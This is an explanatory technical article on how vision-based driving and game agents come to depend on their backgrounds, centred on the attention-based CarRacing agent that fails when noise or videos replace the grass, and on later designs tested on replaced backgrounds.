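# Spurious background dependence in vision-based driving and game agents: how learned attention fails under noise and video backgrounds

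## Why an agent trained on one scene can come to depend on its background

Spurious background dependence is a fault in programs that use images to drive, play games or control robots. Such a program does well in the scenery where it learned its task but badly when the scenery changes, even if the road, the ball or the enemies look the same. Researchers have found the fault in racing games, Atari games, simulated walking bodies, robot arms and steering networks for real cars, and it persists in 2026. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, tested robot controllers built on large vision-language models, networks pretrained on pictures and text. Several of them carried out the wrong task because the camera viewpoint had been paired with that task in training. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action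 Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, likewise attribute these models' brittleness under changes in visual surroundings to misleading correlations in the training data.

### Agents, policies and tests

In this field, an agent is a program that receives an observation at each time step and returns an action. The observation is an image or a short stack of recent images, and the action might be a steering angle or a button press. The policy is the learned rule that turns the observation into the action. In most modern agents, it is a neural network, a long formula with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start at random values, and training adjusts them. In end-to-end driving, a single network turns camera images into steering or a planned path.

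Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, divides training methods by their source of feedback. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts and receives a reward, such as points scored or distance covered, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make well-rewarded actions more likely. In imitation learning, the agent learns from recordings of a human driver or a strong player. The simplest form, behavioural cloning, treats each recorded frame as a separate example and minimises the average difference between the policy's action and the expert's. Neither kind of feedback shows which pixels matter. A person can see that the hills beside a race track are decoration, but a reward or a recorded steering angle is only a number, so training does not penalise a policy for relying on the hills if its actions earn high rewards or match the expert's.

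Background means any part of the image, at any distance from the camera, that could change without changing which action is right. For example, a score counter in the corner of a game screen is background if the correct move does not depend on the score. A spurious correlation is a statistical link in the training data that does not reflect what makes an action right. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right action in training but not after conditions change.

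Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network on a toy task, telling pictures of stars from moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network sorted new pictures of the same sort correctly but fell to chance level when the shapes appeared in other places, so it had learned location. The earlier test could not have exposed this, because rules based on shape, location or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) all give the same answers when the test pictures come from the same source as the training pictures.

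Evidence of background dependence therefore has to come from tests under changed conditions. A zero-shot test puts the policy into such conditions with no further training. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines it as also allowing no data from the new setting. In a background replacement, the experimenter swaps only the background, for a colour, a picture, a video or noise. Standard practice in reinforcement learning included no such tests, and the survey points out that the usual benchmarks, Atari games and the physics simulator MuJoCo, evaluate a policy on exactly the environment in which it trained.

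A failed replacement test shows that a policy depends on the background, but not which part of the background matters. To find that part, researchers often use a saliency map, a heat map made after training that estimates how much each image region affects the output. Some agents also contain attention, a learned computation that scores parts of the input and passes on mainly the high-scoring parts. Unlike a saliency map, which is an outside estimate, attention scores influence the agent because they determine what information reaches the rest of the policy.

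### Constant, correlated and independent backgrounds

How a policy comes to rely on its background depends on how that background varied in training. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) write an observation as a combination of two functions of the game's underlying state, and the agent receives only this combination. One function produces features that keep their meaning in every level, such as the player, monsters and items, while the other produces features that change from level to level, such as textures and scenery.

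A background that never changes, such as one track with the same sky and grass colour throughout, can't help an agent predict which way to turn because it looks the same in frames that call for a left turn and in frames that call for a right turn. Training therefore doesn't push the network to depend on the background, but it also doesn't remove the many dependencies that come from random starting weights.

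When the background is correlated with the right action, relying on it lowers the training error. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of cows, which stand on grass in most photographs. A network that detects grass gets most of the cow pictures right but fails on a cow on a beach. In a side-scrolling game such as Sonic, the clouds play the same role as the grass. Let u be the factors that determine the right action and v all the others, including background and viewpoint. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) states that shortcuts arise when u and v are not independent in the training data, that is, when p(u, v) ≠ p(u)p(v), because v then carries information about the action through u.

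If the background varies independently of the right action, any weight the agent puts on it adds random error, so training shrinks that weight. Data augmentation, which randomly alters training images, creates this independence on purpose. Variety alone is not enough if the varied feature still predicts the task. Xing and colleagues raised the number of camera viewpoints in a simulated robot's training data from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own viewpoint, and success on unfamiliar pairings of task and viewpoint dropped to zero. They also trained a real robot arm on two instructions, each recorded from its own viewpoint, and its success rate was 0.2 when the viewpoint no longer matched the instruction. Adding recordings of a third object from both viewpoints broke the link between viewpoint and instruction and raised the rate to 0.75.

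Whether an agent learns a shortcut also depends on the model, not only on the data. Gerigk and colleagues trained several models on the same recordings. SmolVLA, a small model, showed no shortcut behaviour, but most versions with a different vision-language network did worse, including one whose network led benchmarks. In the three models whose internals they analysed, visual information in the early layers shifted the action towards the misleading cue. The models differed in how much the later layers used the written instruction to correct this shift.

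A constant background can do damage even though it appears harmless under Xing and colleagues' condition, p(u, v) = p(u)p(v). One unchanging track satisfies this condition because a constant is independent of everything. A controller with three terms is enough to demonstrate the damage.

### A controller with a constant background

Suppose the steering command is

steer = r + c·g + b

Suppose the agent's steering command is r + cg + b. The road signal r is the correct steering as read from the position of the road, and it averages zero over the training laps. The value g describes the background, such as its brightness, c is the weight on it, and b is a fixed offset. On the training track g = 1 in every frame, so the error is always c + b, and any pair with c + b = 0 gives the correct steering. This includes c = 0 with b = 0, and c = 5 with b = −5.

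Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the error fastest. When g = 1, the squared error is (c + b)², and its slope is 2(c + b) with respect to both c and b. The two weights therefore always move by the same amount, and the difference between them never changes. If they start at c = 0.5 and b = 0.1, their sum is 0.6, so each has to fall by 0.3. Training stops at c = 0.2 and b = −0.2, where the error is zero. If the background is then repainted so that g = 3, the command becomes r + 0.6 − 0.2, and the steering is off by 0.4 on every frame.

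The final weight on the background is half the starting difference, (c₀ − b₀)/2, whatever the values. Even a start with no background dependence can end with some: from c = 0 and b = 0.1, training arrives at c = −0.05 and b = 0.05. More laps change nothing, because the slope is zero everywhere on the line b + c = 0. (The road signal stays out of this because it averages zero. If r had a trainable weight of its own, the error in that weight would separate from c + b in the average squared error, and training would correct it without touching the background.)

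If the background instead takes the values 1 and 3 equally often, independently of the road, zero error requires both c + b = 0 and 3c + b = 0, which hold only when c = b = 0. This independent variation removes the dependence that the constant background left in place.

Large networks have many such lines of equally good solutions. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can return many predictors that score equally well on held-out data from the training setting but can behave very differently in use. Song and colleagues proved a version of the leftover-weight result for a one-step control problem with a linear policy. With a single training level, gradient descent cannot remove the part of the random starting weights that lies in directions where the training error is flat. More levels leave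 fewer flat directions. Unlike g, the level-specific features in their problem vary with the state of the game, but the leftover weight arises in the same way.

*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) extends the argument to two-layer networks whose training data leave some input directions unused. The weights on those directions keep their starting values, so a small change to the input along them can flip the network's answer. Smaller starting weights or a penalty on large weights reduces the effect. Similarly, in the toy controller, starting values of 0.05 and 0.01 cut the steering error at g = 3 from 0.4 to 0.04, and a penalty on b² + c² pulls both weights along the line towards zero. *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space* (2022) reports that noise in the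 unused directions also limits the weights, but somewhat reduces accuracy.

Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, measured what training leaves unchanged in a small network with 4,810 weights that learned to read handwritten digits. Along about 3,000 directions in weight space, small changes in the starting values remained almost unaltered after training. Shifting the trained weights along these directions had virtually no effect on ordinary test digits, but on images of white noise it had roughly as much effect as a shift along any other direction. The shifts also affected how the network handled digits with inverted colours. None of these networks was a driving agent, so experiments are still needed to measure the size of the effect in a full driving agent.

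### How a small error grows when the agent acts

An agent's actions change what it sees next, whereas an image classifier receives the same next photograph even if it mislabels the current one. An open-loop test compares a policy's output with a recording, while in a closed-loop test the policy's own actions determine the images that follow. A policy can match the recording closely in an open-loop test and still drive off the road in a closed-loop one.

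The controller's constant error of 0.4 makes the car drift to one side. If the road signal r stays accurate away from the centre, the drift can end where r = −0.4 cancels the error. The car then runs parallel to the centre line, which is tolerable on a wide road. But a learned road signal also comes from images, and an expert's laps contain few images from the edge of the road, so r may be wrong there too. If it is, the car drifts further, into views that were even rarer in training, a process called compounding error.

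*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a bound on how many mistakes a policy trained to imitate an expert can make. Suppose the policy errs with probability ε on the frames the expert would meet, in a run of T steps. At each step, the first mistake happens with probability of about ε, and every remaining step, up to T of them, may then go wrong. Summing over T steps gives at most T²ε mistakes on average. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the policy would average 0.1 mistakes per run if no mistake led to another, while the bound allows 10. The bound describes the worst case, and a policy that recovers quickly does much better.

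They also observed this in Super Tux Kart, a racing game. Their controller was hardly more complicated than the one above, a weighted sum of the colour values in a 25-by-19-pixel image plus an offset. Further laps by the human expert did not reduce its falls from the track, because the laps were much alike and did not show how to recover. In Super Mario Bros., the imitating player got stuck against obstacles because the expert had always jumped well before reaching them. Their remedy, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), lets the policy act, asks the expert for the correct action in the situations it reached, and retrains on all the data collected so far. After 15 rounds, the kart no longer fell off the track.

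*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) traces reports of compounding error back to 1988 and describes it as milder for discrete actions, such as pressing buttons, than for continuous ones, such as steering. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that with continuous actions, the error of a smooth, deterministic imitator can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a system that damps disturbances by itself. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) puts the possible growth at 2^H over H steps. Simchowitz and colleagues also showed that expert data avoid the problem if they spread widely enough over the possible situations.

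A reinforcement learning agent automatically sees some variety, because it trains on the views its own mistakes produce, but those views still show the training scenery. The same holds for DAgger in Super Tux Kart, where every correction came from one track, so the controller practiced driving from bad positions only against that track's background.

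## The CarRacing agent whose attention moved from the road to noise

CarRacing, a game researchers use to test learning programs, draws a new track for every run but always surrounds it with the same green grass. *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents* (Tang, Nguyen and Ha, 2020) presents a CarRacing player, AttentionAgent, that steers using only the positions of ten small squares of the image. In the original game, these squares lie mostly along the edges of the road. When random noise replaced the grass, all ten squares landed on the noise and the car covered almost none of the track.

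The camera follows the car from above. Each observation is a colour image of 96 by 96 pixels, and each action sets the steering, accelerator and brake. Gymnasium's *Car Racing*, the game's official description, calls it the easiest control task to learn from pixels. The track has N tiles. The car earns 1000/N points for each tile it reaches and loses 0.1 points per frame, so a full lap in 732 frames scores 1000 − 73.2 = 926.8. A run lasts at most 1,000 frames. If the car strays far from the track, it loses 100 points and the run ends early. Researchers count the game as solved when an agent averages more than 900 points over 100 runs.

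The road is about 21 pixels wide in the agent's image, based on the dimensions in Tang's *car racing*, the modified game code behind the study. It is mid-grey, with red and white markers on the sharp bends. A black instrument panel fills the bottom 12 rows of pixels, and most of the rest of the image is grass.

### From an image to ten positions

AttentionAgent first cuts the image into patches. A window of 7 by 7 pixels moves across the image 4 pixels at a time, so neighbouring patches overlap by 3 pixels. The window fits in 23 positions across and 23 down, which makes 529 patches. Each patch has 49 pixels with three colour values each, or 147 numbers. A table X holds the patches, one per row.

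The agent then compares every patch with every other. A learned matrix Wk reduces the 147 numbers of a patch to 4, its "key", and a learned matrix Wq reduces them to another 4, its "query". Multiplying one patch's key by another patch's query, number by number, and adding the products gives a match value. All the match values together become the attention matrix

A = softmax( (XWk)(XWq)ᵀ / √147 )

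which has 529 rows and 529 columns. The 147 under the root is the number of values per patch, usually written d_in, and dividing by its root keeps the match values from growing too large. Softmax then treats each row separately. It replaces each value v with eᵛ and divides by the row's total, so that every row adds up to 1. A row of three match values 2, 0 and 0, for instance, becomes roughly 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11.

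Tang and colleagues describe the result as a vote. Each patch splits one vote among all 529 patches, and the sum of column j is the total that patch j receives. The average total is 1. The agent keeps only the K = 10 patches with the highest totals. The formula does not encode location, so a patch's total depends only on its own colours and those of the other patches in the frame.

The controller receives only the positions of the ten patches, as 20 numbers between 0 and 1. It is an LSTM, a small network with a memory that carries over from frame to frame. It has 16 units, and a final layer turns their output into the three driving commands. Because the controller receives no colours, it cannot check whether a position marks a kerb, grass or anything else.

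Pinto (2025), in *Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects*, rebuilt the agent with a different selection step and explained why it can drive on positions alone. Selection and control develop together in training, so if the selection step always picks the same kind of thing, the controller can treat every position as the position of that thing. In CarRacing, a list of positions along the road's edge is enough to steer by.

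The whole agent has 3,667 trainable parameters: 592 for the keys, 592 for the queries and 2,483 for the controller. Tang and colleagues compared it with two conventional networks, one with 445,955 parameters and the other with 4.7 million.

Gradient descent can't easily train such an agent, because a tiny change to a weight usually leaves the same ten patches selected and only occasionally swaps one for another, so the selection step provides no gradient to follow. Tang and colleagues instead used an evolutionary method, CMA-ES (Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategy). In each generation, it randomly draws 256 variants of the weights around a current best guess. Each variant is tested on 16 runs, for a total of 4,096 runs per generation. The method then moves the guess towards the variants with the best average scores and adjusts how widely it searches in each direction. Pinto puts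 the original experiment at 2,000 generations, or more than 8 million runs.

All of those runs took place on green grass, so nobody could tell from the training scores whether a selection step would rank noise above the road. The same was true of the three-term controller with its constant background.

### Scores in the original game and after small changes

In the original game, AttentionAgent averaged 914 points over 100 runs, equivalent to a full lap in 860 frames. The patches it selected were mostly on the road's borders and shifted to the bends before the car turned. More were on the left than on the right, which fits the game, where the car always drives anticlockwise. Tang and colleagues also sampled patches by rank from 20 runs. Patches with the red and white markers had the highest attention totals, plain stretches of road border had lower ones, and featureless patches had totals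 near zero.

They then ran three zero-shot tests, each with a different change. In the colour test, the game added one random number between −0.2 and 0.2 to the road's colour values and another to the grass's, on a scale from 0 to 1. The bar test blacked out a strip about 7 pixels wide on each side of the agent's image. In the blob test, a red blob stayed in a fixed position ahead and to the right of the car.

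For comparison, the researchers put three other agents through the same tests. The first was a world model, which compresses each image into a short code, learns to predict the next codes, and uses these to drive. The second had the same structure, but a genetic algorithm evolved all its parts together. The third was trained with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a common gradient-based reinforcement learning method. The figures after ± are standard deviations between runs.

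| Agent | Original | Colour change | Side bars | Red blob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttentionAgent | 914 ± 15 | 866 ± 112 | 900 ± 35 | 898 ± 53 |
| World model | 901 ± 37 | 655 ± 353 | 166 ± 137 | 446 ± 299 |
| Genetic algorithm | 859 ± 79 | 442 ± 362 | 675 ± 254 | 833 ± 135 |
| PPO | 865 ± 159 | 505 ± 464 | 615 ± 217 | 855 ± 172 |

The world model's score fell from 901 to 166, even though the bars cover only the margins. Tang and colleagues suspect that a code trained to reconstruct the whole image keeps scenery that driving doesn't need. AttentionAgent lost at most 48 points, although its scores varied much more from run to run after the colour change.

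The table supports a narrower claim than the paper's summary that AttentionAgent generalises well while the other methods fail. PPO's score fell by only 10 points with the red blob and the genetic algorithm's by 26, so an agent can cope with that change without selecting patches. Tang and colleagues also write that their modifications "are catered to attention-based methods". None of the changes gave the grass a rich texture, so its patches still looked much alike when it was darker or lighter.

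Even the colour test may have changed the grass more than its description suggests. The game paints a grid of lighter green squares over a darker green. In Tang's code, the random shift applies only to the darker green, so on some tracks the squares must stand out more than they did in training. This could partly explain why the colour change lowered AttentionAgent's performance more than the bars or the blob did.

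Results were similar in a second game, DoomTakeCover, where the player looks into a room, dodges fireballs and earns a point for every step it survives. AttentionAgent, evolved from scratch for this game, scored 1,125 in the original room, 934 with higher walls, 1,120 with a new floor texture and 1,035 with a block of text hovering in view. The world model fell from 959 in the original room to between 218 and 243 in the modified ones. Scores in this game vary widely from run to run, with a standard deviation of 589 for AttentionAgent in the original room, so its smaller drops mean little.

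### A false lane, a cat and random noise

AttentionAgent failed under larger changes. When Tang and colleagues drew a second lane in a different tint beside the real one, the car crossed over and drove along it. The false lane is part of the background but looks like a road, and on the training tracks the only things that looked like road edges were the edges of the real road. The selection step ranks patches by appearance, and the controller receives only their positions, so neither has information that would identify the second lane as false. The researchers attribute the agent's robustness mostly to attending to the right thing, not to logical reasoning.

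In the next test, YouTube videos replaced the grass. The game code draws the video first and the road on top of it, so the road stayed in full view. In one clip, the car stopped while the agent's attention was on a cat with a white belly. In another, attention went to a match in the arcade game *The King of Fighters*. The cat's belly may have drawn attention because white markers were among the highest-ranked patches in training, and a selection step that favours white at the roadside will also favour it on a cat.

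In the noise test, the code gives every point of the background three random colour values between 0 and 255 and draws new ones for each frame. All the selected patches now fell on noise. The score was −58 ± 12. Since a car loses 100 points over 1,000 frames, one that used up its time would get this score by visiting about 4% of the track's tiles.

Noise takes all ten places partly because noise patches differ from one another more than grass patches do. In the original game, patches of plain grass look nearly identical, so their totals are nearly equal, and a road edge that scores higher than one of them scores higher than almost all. Among several hundred noise patches, some will by chance have a pattern of colours that gets a high total, and a road edge has to score higher than nearly all the noise patches to be in the top ten. The votes also change, because most of the patches casting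 them are now noise.

A hypothetical example, not a measurement by Tang and colleagues, shows how noise can keep the road out of the top 10 patches. Suppose 500 noise patches have normally distributed scores, and a road edge scores 1.5 standard deviations above their mean. The road edge then outscores 93.3% of the noise patches, but the remaining 6.7%, about 33 patches, rank above it. If the scores are independent of each other, this count varies by about 6 from one frame to the next and practically never falls below 10, so a rule that selects the top 10 patches practically never picks the road edge.

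In this example, the road edge would need a score about 2.05 standard deviations above the mean to reach the top ten. Raising K to 20 lowers that threshold only to 1.75. Having fewer noise patches would help more. With 150 of them, about 10 would outrank the edge.

The road's actual advantage may be smaller than 1.5 standard deviations. A simple edge detector could add up the green values in one half of a patch and subtract those in the other half. Grass has a green value of 0.8 and the road 0.4, so the two sides of a road edge differ by 0.4 per pixel. Replacing the grass with noise, which averages 0.5, cuts the difference to 0.1 per pixel, or 2.45 over half a patch (24.5 pixels). On pure noise, the detector's output has a standard deviation of about 2.0 if every pixel varies independently (0.29 per pixel, times the square root of 49). The road edge is then only about 1.2 standard deviations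 above the average noise patch, and nearly 60 patches out of 500 would outrank it. The same detector works perfectly on plain grass because its output there is zero everywhere except at an edge.

### Agents that trained in the noise

Training in noise did not bring the agent's attention back to the road, so unfamiliarity does not fully explain the failure. Tang and colleagues evolved new agents from scratch with the noisy background and varied K, the number of selected patches. They wondered whether a smaller K would force the agent to focus on the road, but with K = 5 or fewer the patches still fell on noise. Average scores were 452 ± 210 for K = 5, 577 ± 243 for K = 10 and 660 ± 259 for K = 20, and performance also improved at K = 30. None comes near the 900 points needed to solve the game, but all drive around much of the track.

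The agent has trouble selecting the road partly because its selection step is so simple. Pinto points out that keys and queries computed by a purely linear formula cannot favour middling values such as grey. The road is grey and slightly darker than the average of the noise. A linear rule that ranks the road above the noise because it is darker must rank the black instrument panel higher still, and the panel has more than enough plain black patches to fill all ten places. The red and white markers have more extreme colours than the road, but they appear only on sharp bends.

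The agent can drive without attending to the road because the noise patches it selects are scattered over the area outside it. The noise is new in every frame, so the selected positions change too, and after a few frames the strip they leave empty is the road. The web version of *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents* describes the controller as having learned to avoid the selected locations. Tang and Ha (2020) write more specifically, in *Using Selective Attention in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, that the agent appears to estimate where the lane is from the number of selected patches on the left and right of the screen.

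Such counting works but is imprecise. If a straight road 21 pixels wide runs up the middle of the image, with 37.5 pixels of noise on either side, and the agent picks ten noise patches at random, about five fall on each side. If the car then drifts until the road lies 10 pixels to the right of the centre, the noise is 47.5 pixels wide on the left and 27.5 on the right, and on average 6.3 of the ten patches fall on the left. Chance alone moves this count by about 1.6 in either direction, so a single frame is weak evidence of whether the car has drifted.

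More patches give a better estimate. With K = 20, the count on the left rises from 10 to 12.7, with a chance variation of about 2.2. The controller can also use its memory to combine frames. Ten frames with ten patches each give 100 positions, of which 63 instead of 50 fall on the left, with a chance variation of only 5. But ten frames take a fifth of a second, during which the car keeps moving, and this delay may be one reason the agents remain mediocre drivers.

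The calculation is consistent with the rise in scores with K, but it doesn't prove that better counting caused the rise. Going from 10 to 20 patches also gives the controller 20 more inputs and 1,280 more weights. With one reported score for each K, luck in training could also explain part of the difference.

*Towards Self-Attention Based Visual Navigation in the Real World* (Ruiz-Serra, White and colleagues, 2022) applied the same design to three-dimensional mazes, where the agent collects apples on the way to a goal. Agents that selected fewer patches (a smaller K) scored higher in the training maze but did worse in mazes with other layouts, colours and textures. When the input also included depth (the distance from the camera to each point), fewer of the selected patches fell on wall patterns and the score panel. Agents that received only depth, without colours or textures, competed well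 in unfamiliar mazes.

Other designs have since handled some unfamiliar backgrounds in CarRacing. One, from *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer* (2021), changes how the image reaches the selection step.

### Attention on the background in agents that drive well

Attention on the background does not by itself prove that an agent will fail. When noise surrounds the road, both agents with K = 10 attend only to the noise, yet the one trained on grass scores −58 and the one trained in noise scores 577. A picture of their selected patches would not show which of them can drive, because the difference is in how their controllers use the ten positions. The controller trained on grass steers by them as if they were road edges, while the one trained in noise steers away from them.

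Pinto's agent attends to the background and drives very well, averaging 910 points. It groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour into regions, about 13 per frame, and passes only the centre of a single region to the controller. The evolved agent selects the smaller of the grass areas beside the road, which usually lies in the direction of the next turn. Pinto also evolved the original patch design again on the same reduced budget (128 variants, 8 runs for each and 1,000 generations), and that design averaged 889.

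The green of the grass is background, but the border of the grass area is also the border of the road. An agent can therefore infer the course of the road from the grass, as long as the grass forms regions that the agent can recognise. Pinto trained and tested only on ordinary grass. Random noise would probably break the background into many small regions, and the controller would lose the region it relies on.

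In larger image networks, attention can settle on background patches for another reason. A vision transformer also divides an image into patches, but its layers repeatedly mix information between them. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) reports evidence that large, sufficiently trained models use redundant patches to store information about the whole image. A heat map of such a network may therefore highlight a piece of empty sky where the network has stored information about the object in the foreground.

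Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, traced how this happens in DINOv2-L, a pretrained vision transformer, using 100 photographs. The network keeps a summary of the whole image alongside its patches. Certain background patches drew heavily on this summary around layers 13 to 15, but the summary directed unusually strong attention to them only from about layer 18. Blocking the patches from reading the summary reduced these background patches' share of its attention from 0.286 to 0.115, so the attention was partly a product of how the network moves information around.

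AttentionAgent can't store anything in this way, because its patches never exchange their contents. A selected patch of noise carries no information about the road except that the patch lies outside it. The agent's attention is also unusually easy to interpret in one respect, because the controller receives only the ten positions. A picture of the selected patches therefore shows everything that can influence the next action, apart from what the memory retains. In most networks, attention is a much less reliable guide to what influences the output. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (2026), which studies driving agents that receive other vehicles, lanes and route points as 280 separate inputs, repeats the general caution that attention weights need not reflect a model's reasoning. In the 16 scenarios where attention reacted most to risk, attention to other road users rose by 77% under threat.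 This is sensible, but it doesn't by itself establish that the driving depended on this attention.

The same uncertainty applies when the patches land on the right objects. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues showed their maze agents photographs of real places, and the selected patches appeared to mark useful features, but the agents did not have to navigate those places. In DoomTakeCover, AttentionAgent's patches cover the fireballs, as a human observer would expect. They also cover the portrait in the panel at the bottom of the screen, and Tang and colleagues suspect that the controller uses the portrait's fixed position as a reference point for judging distances to the fireballs.

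Pinto's results cast some doubt on whether the fireballs matter to the controller. An agent that passes only one region to its controller ignored them. It attended to the rightmost monster and moved left and right in a steady rhythm, which works because the monsters aim at the player's current position. It averaged 931 points, against 959 for the patch-based agent on the same budget, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Pinto infers that the patch-based agent may also rely mainly on rhythmic movement and disregard the fireball positions it receives. Tang and colleagues changed the walls, the floor and the text but never the fireballs, so their tests cannot show whether the controller uses those positions.

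## Later attempts to make the racing agent survive a new background

AttentionAgent ranks patches by their colours alone, so a detailed background can fill all ten places and leave none for the road. A year after publishing it, two of its three creators, Yujin Tang and David Ha, added a layer called AttentionNeuron between the image and the selection step. In *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer*, they trained the new agent on plain green grass and then replaced the grass with each of four pictures. The car still covered roughly 60 to 75% of the track on three of them, but only about a quarter on the fourth.

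Tang and Ha designed the agent to keep working when its inputs arrive in a scrambled order, much as people can learn to see through a grid of electrodes on the tongue. The web version of *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer* calls the agent's tolerance of new backgrounds a "side-effect".

### How AttentionNeuron reads a shuffled image

Each observation is the last four frames in greyscale. The agent cuts it into 256 non-overlapping patches of 6 by 6 pixels and receives them in shuffled order. Across the four frames, each patch holds 6 × 6 × 4 = 144 numbers.

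Every patch goes through the same two functions. The first returns the patch's list of 144 numbers as its "value", which describes what the patch looks like. The second produces its "key", which describes how the patch has just changed and what the car was doing at the time. It subtracts each frame from the next, which gives 3 × 36 = 108 numbers, and appends the three driving commands of the previous action.

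In AttentionAgent, the queries also come from the patches. In AttentionNeuron they are a fixed table Q with 1,024 different rows, which stays the same for every image. Three learned matrices, Wq, Wk and Wv, convert queries, keys and values to 16 numbers each, and the layer computes

m = softmax( (QWq)(KWk)ᵀ / √16 ) (VWv)

For each query, the softmax gives each of the 256 patches a share, and the shares add up to 1. Each row of the latent code m is an average of the patches' converted values, weighted by these shares. The code always has 1,024 rows of 16 numbers.

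The order of the patches has no effect on m. Suppose a query gives three patches shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their values are 10, 20 and 30. The average is 5 + 6 + 6 = 17. If the third patch comes first, its share moves with it, and the sum becomes 6 + 5 + 6, which is still 17. The shares don't change because each depends only on the patch's own key and a total over all patches.

AttentionAgent's original method then treats the 1,024 rows as a 32 by 32 grid of cells, ranks the cells by the total attention they receive from one another, and passes the grid positions of the top ten to the LSTM controller. Each position now identifies a query rather than a place on the screen.

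The layer thus discards the location of every patch. If the road shifts sideways by exactly six pixels, the patches with its edges move over by one place but keep their contents, so the code barely changes. The agent has to work out the car's situation from the patches' contents. For example, a left road edge has grass on its left, and a slanted edge indicates a bend. Motion may also help, since distant parts of the scene sweep across the image faster than nearby ones when the car turns. In Tang and Ha's trials, single-pixel patches, which can't contain an edge, did not work, while 4-by-4-pixel patches worked to some extent.

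The first version of the agent jittered left and right along the whole course. Tang and Ha suspect that this was because the keys were computed from the differences between frames. On a straight road the edges hardly move in the image, so these differences contain little information, and swerving increases it. They reduced the jitter by blending each code with the previous one, using a small extra network to set the proportion. Training took 4,000 generations, or more than 16 million runs, and about ten days on 256 processors.

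### NetRand, a filter with random weights

Tang and Ha compared their agent with NetRand, a form of data augmentation that Lee, Lee and colleagues described in *Network Randomization* (2019). During training, NetRand passes the images through a convolution with random weights. A convolution replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of that pixel and its neighbours, using the same weights everywhere in the image. New weights change the colours and contrasts but leave the shapes roughly where they were.

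A filter that only mixes the three colour values of each pixel shows the effect. The road's colour is (0.4, 0.4, 0.4) and the grass's is (0.4, 0.8, 0.4). With weights of 1, −0.5 and 0.3, the road becomes 0.32 and the grass 0.12. With weights of −0.2, 0.9 and 0.1, the road is still 0.32, but the grass is 0.68. Because the grass can be darker or brighter than the road, a policy that identifies grass by its brightness fails in training and has to find another cue. In the three-term controller, letting the background value g vary independently of the road had the same effect.

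After training, a single random filter would make the agent's decisions erratic, so Lee and colleagues average over several. Their method outperformed other regularization and augmentation methods in a platform game, a 3D exploration task and simulated robot control.

NetRand is limited in CarRacing because it applies the same weights across the image. An evenly coloured area stays evenly coloured, so the policy never trains on a detailed background. Wang, Kang and colleagues similarly criticise random convolution and related methods for changing images only locally, which limits both the variety they add and the improvement in unfamiliar environments.

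### Scores on four replaced backgrounds

Tang and Ha trained NetRand alone and as an input layer for AttentionAgent, then tested every agent zero-shot on four pictures labelled KOF (presumably *The King of Fighters* again), Mt. Fuji, Ukiyoe (a style of Japanese woodblock print) and DS. The scores are averages over 100 runs, with standard deviations.

| Agent | Original | KOF | Mt. Fuji | Ukiyoe | DS |
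|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttentionAgent | 901 ± 54 | −81 ± 4 | −57 ± 38 | −107 ± 50 | −56 ± 23 |
| NetRand | 480 ± 144 | 20 ± 84 | 356 ± 159 | 533 ± 111 | −27 ± 34 |
| NetRand + AttentionAgent | 885 ± 64 | −51 ± 14 | 709 ± 94 | 656 ± 131 | 122 ± 134 |
| AttentionNeuron | 801 ± 147 | 646 ± 189 | 503 ± 152 | 661 ± 140 | 171 ± 146 |

AttentionAgent fails on all four pictures. It averages −107 on Ukiyoe, and a car that reaches no tiles scores −100, so in some runs the car must also have been penalized for leaving the playing field.

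AttentionNeuron has the highest average on three pictures, but its lead is large only on KOF. With 100 runs and a standard deviation of about 140, each average is uncertain by about 14 points, so 661 against 656 on Ukiyoe is a tie. On Mt. Fuji, NetRand with AttentionAgent leads by 206 points. Over all four pictures, AttentionNeuron averages 495 and the NetRand combination 359, but without KOF the combination leads 496 to 445. A ranking that depends on one picture is weak evidence that either method is better in general. Tang and Ha do not report training any method more than once, so random variation in training could account for some of the differences.

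Tang and Ha write that AttentionNeuron generalises well to most of the backgrounds "with only mild performance drops". This is fair for KOF and Ukiyoe, where it keeps more than 80% of its original score, but on Mt. Fuji it loses more than a third. Every agent fails on DS, where the best score, 171, corresponds to about 27% of the track. Tang and Ha mention that pictures of the agent's attention could help to analyse failures, but they don't analyse this one. No agent comes near 900 points, the score that counts as solving the game, on any replaced background.

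Robustness also comes with lower scores in the original game. AttentionNeuron scores 100 points less than AttentionAgent, while NetRand with AttentionAgent scores only 16 less. NetRand alone never learned to drive well.

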